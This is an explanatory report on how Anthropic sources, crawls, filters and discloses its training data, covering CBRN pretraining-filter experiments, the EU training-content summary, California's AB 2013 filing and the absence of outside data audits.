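In its privacy policy on model training, Anthropic now lists much the same four kinds of source as in 2023: public web pages, datasets from third parties, some users' conversations and data it generates itself. The main addition is that the third-party datasets may include "physical texts", which presumably means the scanned print books. They may also include material that others have gathered and "made openly available", a phrase that would describe Books3 as well as a lawful public dataset. Anthropic does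 not name any dataset or say how much of its training data comes from each source.

Anthropic is more specific about crawling. Its help page for website owners describes three bots: ClaudeBot collects pages for possible use in training, Claude-User fetches pages when needed to answer a user's question, and Claude-SearchBot improves search results. An owner can block any of them through robots.txt, or ask them to visit less often. Blocking ClaudeBot signals that Anthropic should exclude the site's future material from its training datasets. Only the person who runs a website can do this, so a novelist can't use it to exclude a book posted on someone else's pirate site.

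On 30 October 2026, three years to the day after its filing with the Copyright Office, Anthropic began to recognise a general signal that means "no AI training". The signal follows a draft based on work by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Website owners can use it without naming ClaudeBot, but if their robots.txt file names ClaudeBot, Anthropic follows that rule over the signal.

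## How Anthropic filters its training data and who can check it

Anthropic's 2023 answer did not cover how the company filters its training data or how outsiders could scrutinise it. The company has since published a detailed experiment on filtering, and laws in the European Union and California now require it to publish summaries of its training data.

### Removing weapons information before training

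*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., August 2025) described how Anthropic had tried removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pre-training data. The alternative is to train on everything and make the model forget the dangerous parts afterwards, but existing methods often leave some of the knowledge behind or damage the model's other abilities.

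A classifier scores each document for harmfulness. The researchers delete every document above a chosen threshold, then train a new model on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, because the same facts can help a student or a weapon-maker.

The team tried several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute searched for names on a list of hazardous terms. Another judged a document to be probably about weapons if a model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counts as harmful, did best in an initial test, with an F1 score of 0.96. A score of 1 means that a classifier flags every harmful document and no harmless ones. Running Sonnet on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so the team chose a much smaller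 model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

That initial test was a poor guide to real data. No labelled documents existed, so the researchers had Claude write both the harmful and the harmless ones. When they later combined the small model with Sonnet in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained without a filter. The team suspected that this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. It also read samples that its classifiers had flagged and found the kind of weapons information it wanted to remove. Reading flagged samples can reveal false alarms but not dangerous documents that a filter missed.

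To measure the effect, the researchers trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew extra documents from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above chance, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The filtered model showed no significant loss in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, prose or code, although the mathematics results varied more than the others.

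The filter removed some dangerous knowledge with little downside, but two thirds of the measured advantage over guessing remained. The models were medium-sized and had little knowledge of the subject even without the filter. A larger model has more dangerous knowledge for a filter to remove, but it may also be better at working out what was removed. The experiment did not test which effect is stronger.

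### Whether the effect lasts

Chen and colleagues left open whether someone could restore the missing knowledge with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an independent study from the same month, tested this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part, reported that a filtered model withstood 10,000 steps of training on more than 300 million tokens of dangerous material, including up to 25,000 papers on topics such as virology and bioweapons. The university said the method was more than ten times as resistant as the best earlier defences.

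This study is much stronger evidence for filtering than Anthropic's 2.9-point difference, but the threat it addresses, an attacker retraining the model, matters less for Claude. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an attacker would normally have to steal them before retraining it freely. The study's main limitation matters more, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool, and Claude can search the web. Filtering can reduce what Claude knows, but Anthropic would still need other safeguards on what Claude looks up and how it responds.

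In a later paper, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the medical material, but kept its abilities in related fields. Filtering tokens gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping related abilities than deleting documents did. It could, for example, remove one dangerous passage from a long biology paper and leave the useful material in the training data.

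### Filtering in the models Anthropic releases

Chen and colleagues reported results only for test models and did not say that Anthropic had used the filter on a released Claude. Anthropic's descriptions of its released models also leave this unclear. In the Claude 4 system card, a technical report published with the models in May 2025, the company said it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. "Classification" could equally mean filtering out weapons content or separating good writing from spam.

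In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic again begins its account of training with a broad description. It calls the data a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's notice on model training and personal data has a paragraph headed "Gathering and filtering training material", but that paragraph describes no filter. The next paragraph says that preparing the data can include removing repeated passages, which makes a model less likely to reproduce its training data.

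OpenAI has been clearer on this point. In the card for its 2025 open-weight model, it said it had filtered pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. Fortune (2025) quoted that passage in an article about *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to filter their data, but "who knows if they do it". Five days later, Anthropic published its experiment, which showed that the company was working on filtering but not whether its customers were using filtered models.

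There is some evidence that Anthropic also looks for another kind of unwanted material in its training data, the questions later used to test a model. If these enter the training data, the model may have seen the answers, and its scores will be too high. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that Anthropic gave the most information about this problem, known as contamination. Readers can use that information to judge the test results, but not to find out whether the training data contains private information or instructions for making weapons.

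### What Anthropic discloses voluntarily

In April 2025, Anthropic completed a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. One question was about how Anthropic promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias, including in training and data collection. Its whole answer, published in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is one sentence referring readers to the model reports on its website for "the latest information about training data and bias evaluation results". It gave similar answers about where its data came from and how it protects intellectual property, and the answer on intellectual property also refers readers to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card.

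Referring to the model reports does not describe a procedure. A reader who wanted to know who approves a dataset, or what happens when a check finds a problem, would have to look in those reports, which may not explain it. A reference to another document can still be a sensible way to keep an answer current.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps to run, uses narrower questions and gives a point for each sufficiently specific answer. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic earned three points on the first 18 indicators, which all concern data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it earned them for naming its methods of acquiring data, identifying its crawler and how to block it, and telling users that it may train on their data.

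Anthropic said that the information, or further detail, was proprietary for 11 of the 15 indicators it missed. These included the main public datasets, the sources of licensed data, the purpose of each processing step, the amount of data and the mix of languages. It added that disclosing the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". The reviewers also rejected the system card's sentence about cleaning and filtering because its terms were too broad and the word "including" left it unclear what else the company did.

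### The summary required by the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that this duty began on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. Enforcement began in August 2026. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

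The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains and explains the template that companies must use. The template covers every stage of training and requires the most detail about public datasets and crawled websites. For licensed data, a company need only say whether it has agreements and whether they cover text, images or other media, because rights holders already know about their own contracts. The Commission does not ask for the proportions of the data mix. Its AI Office can check whether a company has completed the template properly, but will not check whether the company used a particular work.

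On 23 July 2026 Anthropic published a legally required summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and the images at more than 1 billion. It names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and mentions unnamed datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace. It also confirms that Anthropic has commercial licences for text and images, but does not name the rights holders. Seven months earlier, in response to a voluntary request from the Transparency Index, Anthropic had said that its main public datasets and the size of its data were proprietary.

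Other entries give much less detail. Anthropic covers its huge programme of buying and scanning books in one sentence, which lists "acquired physical texts" as a source of part of the data. It describes crawled websites by type, such as reference sites and technical documentation, and adds that they use endings such as .com and .org. Under the template, companies should name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took from each. The Commission also calls for a "summarised narrative form", which gives companies some room for interpretation, but website owners cannot tell from an ending such as .com whether Anthropic used their site.

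Anthropic says it handles illegal content with measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It does not give an error rate or say how much content is removed. The template does not cover dangerous but legal information, such as published research on viruses, so Anthropic could complete it without saying whether it uses the CBRN filter.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab gave the summary a C for transparency (56%) and a D+ for usefulness (49%). The part on crawled data scored only 24% for usefulness. The part on data processing, which includes the sentence about illegal content, scored 90% for transparency, but a good mark there doesn't mean Anthropic has explained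 how its filters work.

Anthropic's results are typical of the large developers. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives all eight Claude summaries it graded a D+ for usefulness, the same grade it gives those for OpenAI's GPT models. Smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative received mostly A grades, which shows that developers can fill in the template in detail, though these smaller ones may have fewer commercial secrets to protect. In a preliminary list, the lab also names six Claude models, including Opus 4.6, that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none.

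AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. But it credited Anthropic with publishing separate summaries for related models, which makes their differences easier to see. Google had used one document for a whole model family.

### The California filing

California's AB 2013, a law on training-data transparency, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI released since 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 items, which the law firm Goodwin lists in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, any data cleaning and its purpose, and the dates of collection and first use. The law does not define how much detail is enough.

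In its filing, Anthropic answers the items in order but, as Goodwin found, does not identify any specific dataset. It says its training data may include material covered by other people's intellectual property rights, and that text from the internet "incidentally" contains personal information. Anthropic says it uses tools to obscure sensitive data where appropriate, and later training to reduce the personal information in Claude's replies.

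Johnston is harsher in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* The title refers to a detection program that classified the whole filing as written by AI. That would matter only if nobody had checked the text against the company's records, and a detector cannot show whether anyone did. Johnston's specific objections carry more weight. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for the dates of data collection, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 did not give them. In the filing, Anthropic also gave no dates of first use and said that the datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

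The filing put the size of the data at "billions of tokens". Johnston estimated that this was too low by a factor of at least 10,000, citing the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for a 2024 model. Anthropic's later figure for Opus 5 supports the criticism, since 10 trillion is 10,000 billion. The two documents differ in other ways too:

| Subject | California filing | EU summary for Claude Opus 5 |
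|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Billions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and 1 billion images |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl |
| Crawled websites | Public internet content | Types of site, but no names |
| Scanned books | No clear mention | "Acquired physical texts" |
| Filtering or cleaning | Tools to obscure sensitive data | A general sentence on removing illegal content |

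Johnston also criticised the filing for leaving out both the scanned books and the pirated ones. Leaving out the scans is hard to defend if Anthropic trained released models on them, as its EU summary suggests for Opus 5. Leaving out the pirated books is less clearly wrong, because AB 2013 covers systems available to the public, and Anthropic has certified that no released model used the LibGen or PiLiMi files. The EU summary is similarly limited to content used to train a model on the European market.

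Johnston thought Anthropic's filing might still be better than any of its competitors'. One competitor, xAI, is challenging the law in court, arguing in part that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. xAI asked an appeal court on 18 November to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

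Even a complete list of datasets would leave out much of what the UK government sought in its guidance. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that laws requiring dataset transparency cannot make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. The results of the CBRN experiment, for example, depended on which classifier the team chose and where it set the threshold, and neither would appear in a list of sources.

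### Has anyone outside inspected the data?

Anthropic lets outsiders test its models, and its Transparency Hub lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic also has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The external assessments described on the hub do not include an audit of training data. Testers can find that Claude knows something dangerous, but they cannot identify the document it learned this from by testing the model. Certifying a management system is also different from inspecting a dataset.

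The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined company practices more directly. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers, including Anthropic, had changed their data protection practices or promised to. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reported that these commitments included clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO said it was monitoring progress. The article did not report that ICO staff had inspected any developer's training data.

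Outsiders have probably come closest to checking Anthropic's training data in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained internal records about the books at issue. But the lawyers were looking for copyright infringement and had no reason to check for weapons information, bias or abuse material. Most such records become public only if a dispute reaches court.

### Secrecy and protected access

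Companies have real reasons not to publish their training data. Goodwin compared the selection and cleaning of data to a "secret recipe" that competitors could copy. The data may also contain personal details and even passwords, so giving more people access creates a privacy risk. A list of the documents that a CBRN filter removed would help someone trying to build a weapon. The UK Government warned in its guidance that criminals could misuse even the methods for finding private information in large datasets. Biderman mentioned that companies also worry about copyright claims, but secrecy for that reason protects only the company.

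These reasons are much weaker against the kind of protected access for auditors that the UK guidance proposed. Synthetic data could help an auditor test a filter, but it wouldn't show where the original data came from. To find that out, an auditor would need to search the company's own systems, for example by comparing its files with a pirate library's catalogue. The auditor could report the matches without taking away any text. Anthropic already uses a similar arrangement for its models, which outside evaluators test through an API without receiving the weights.
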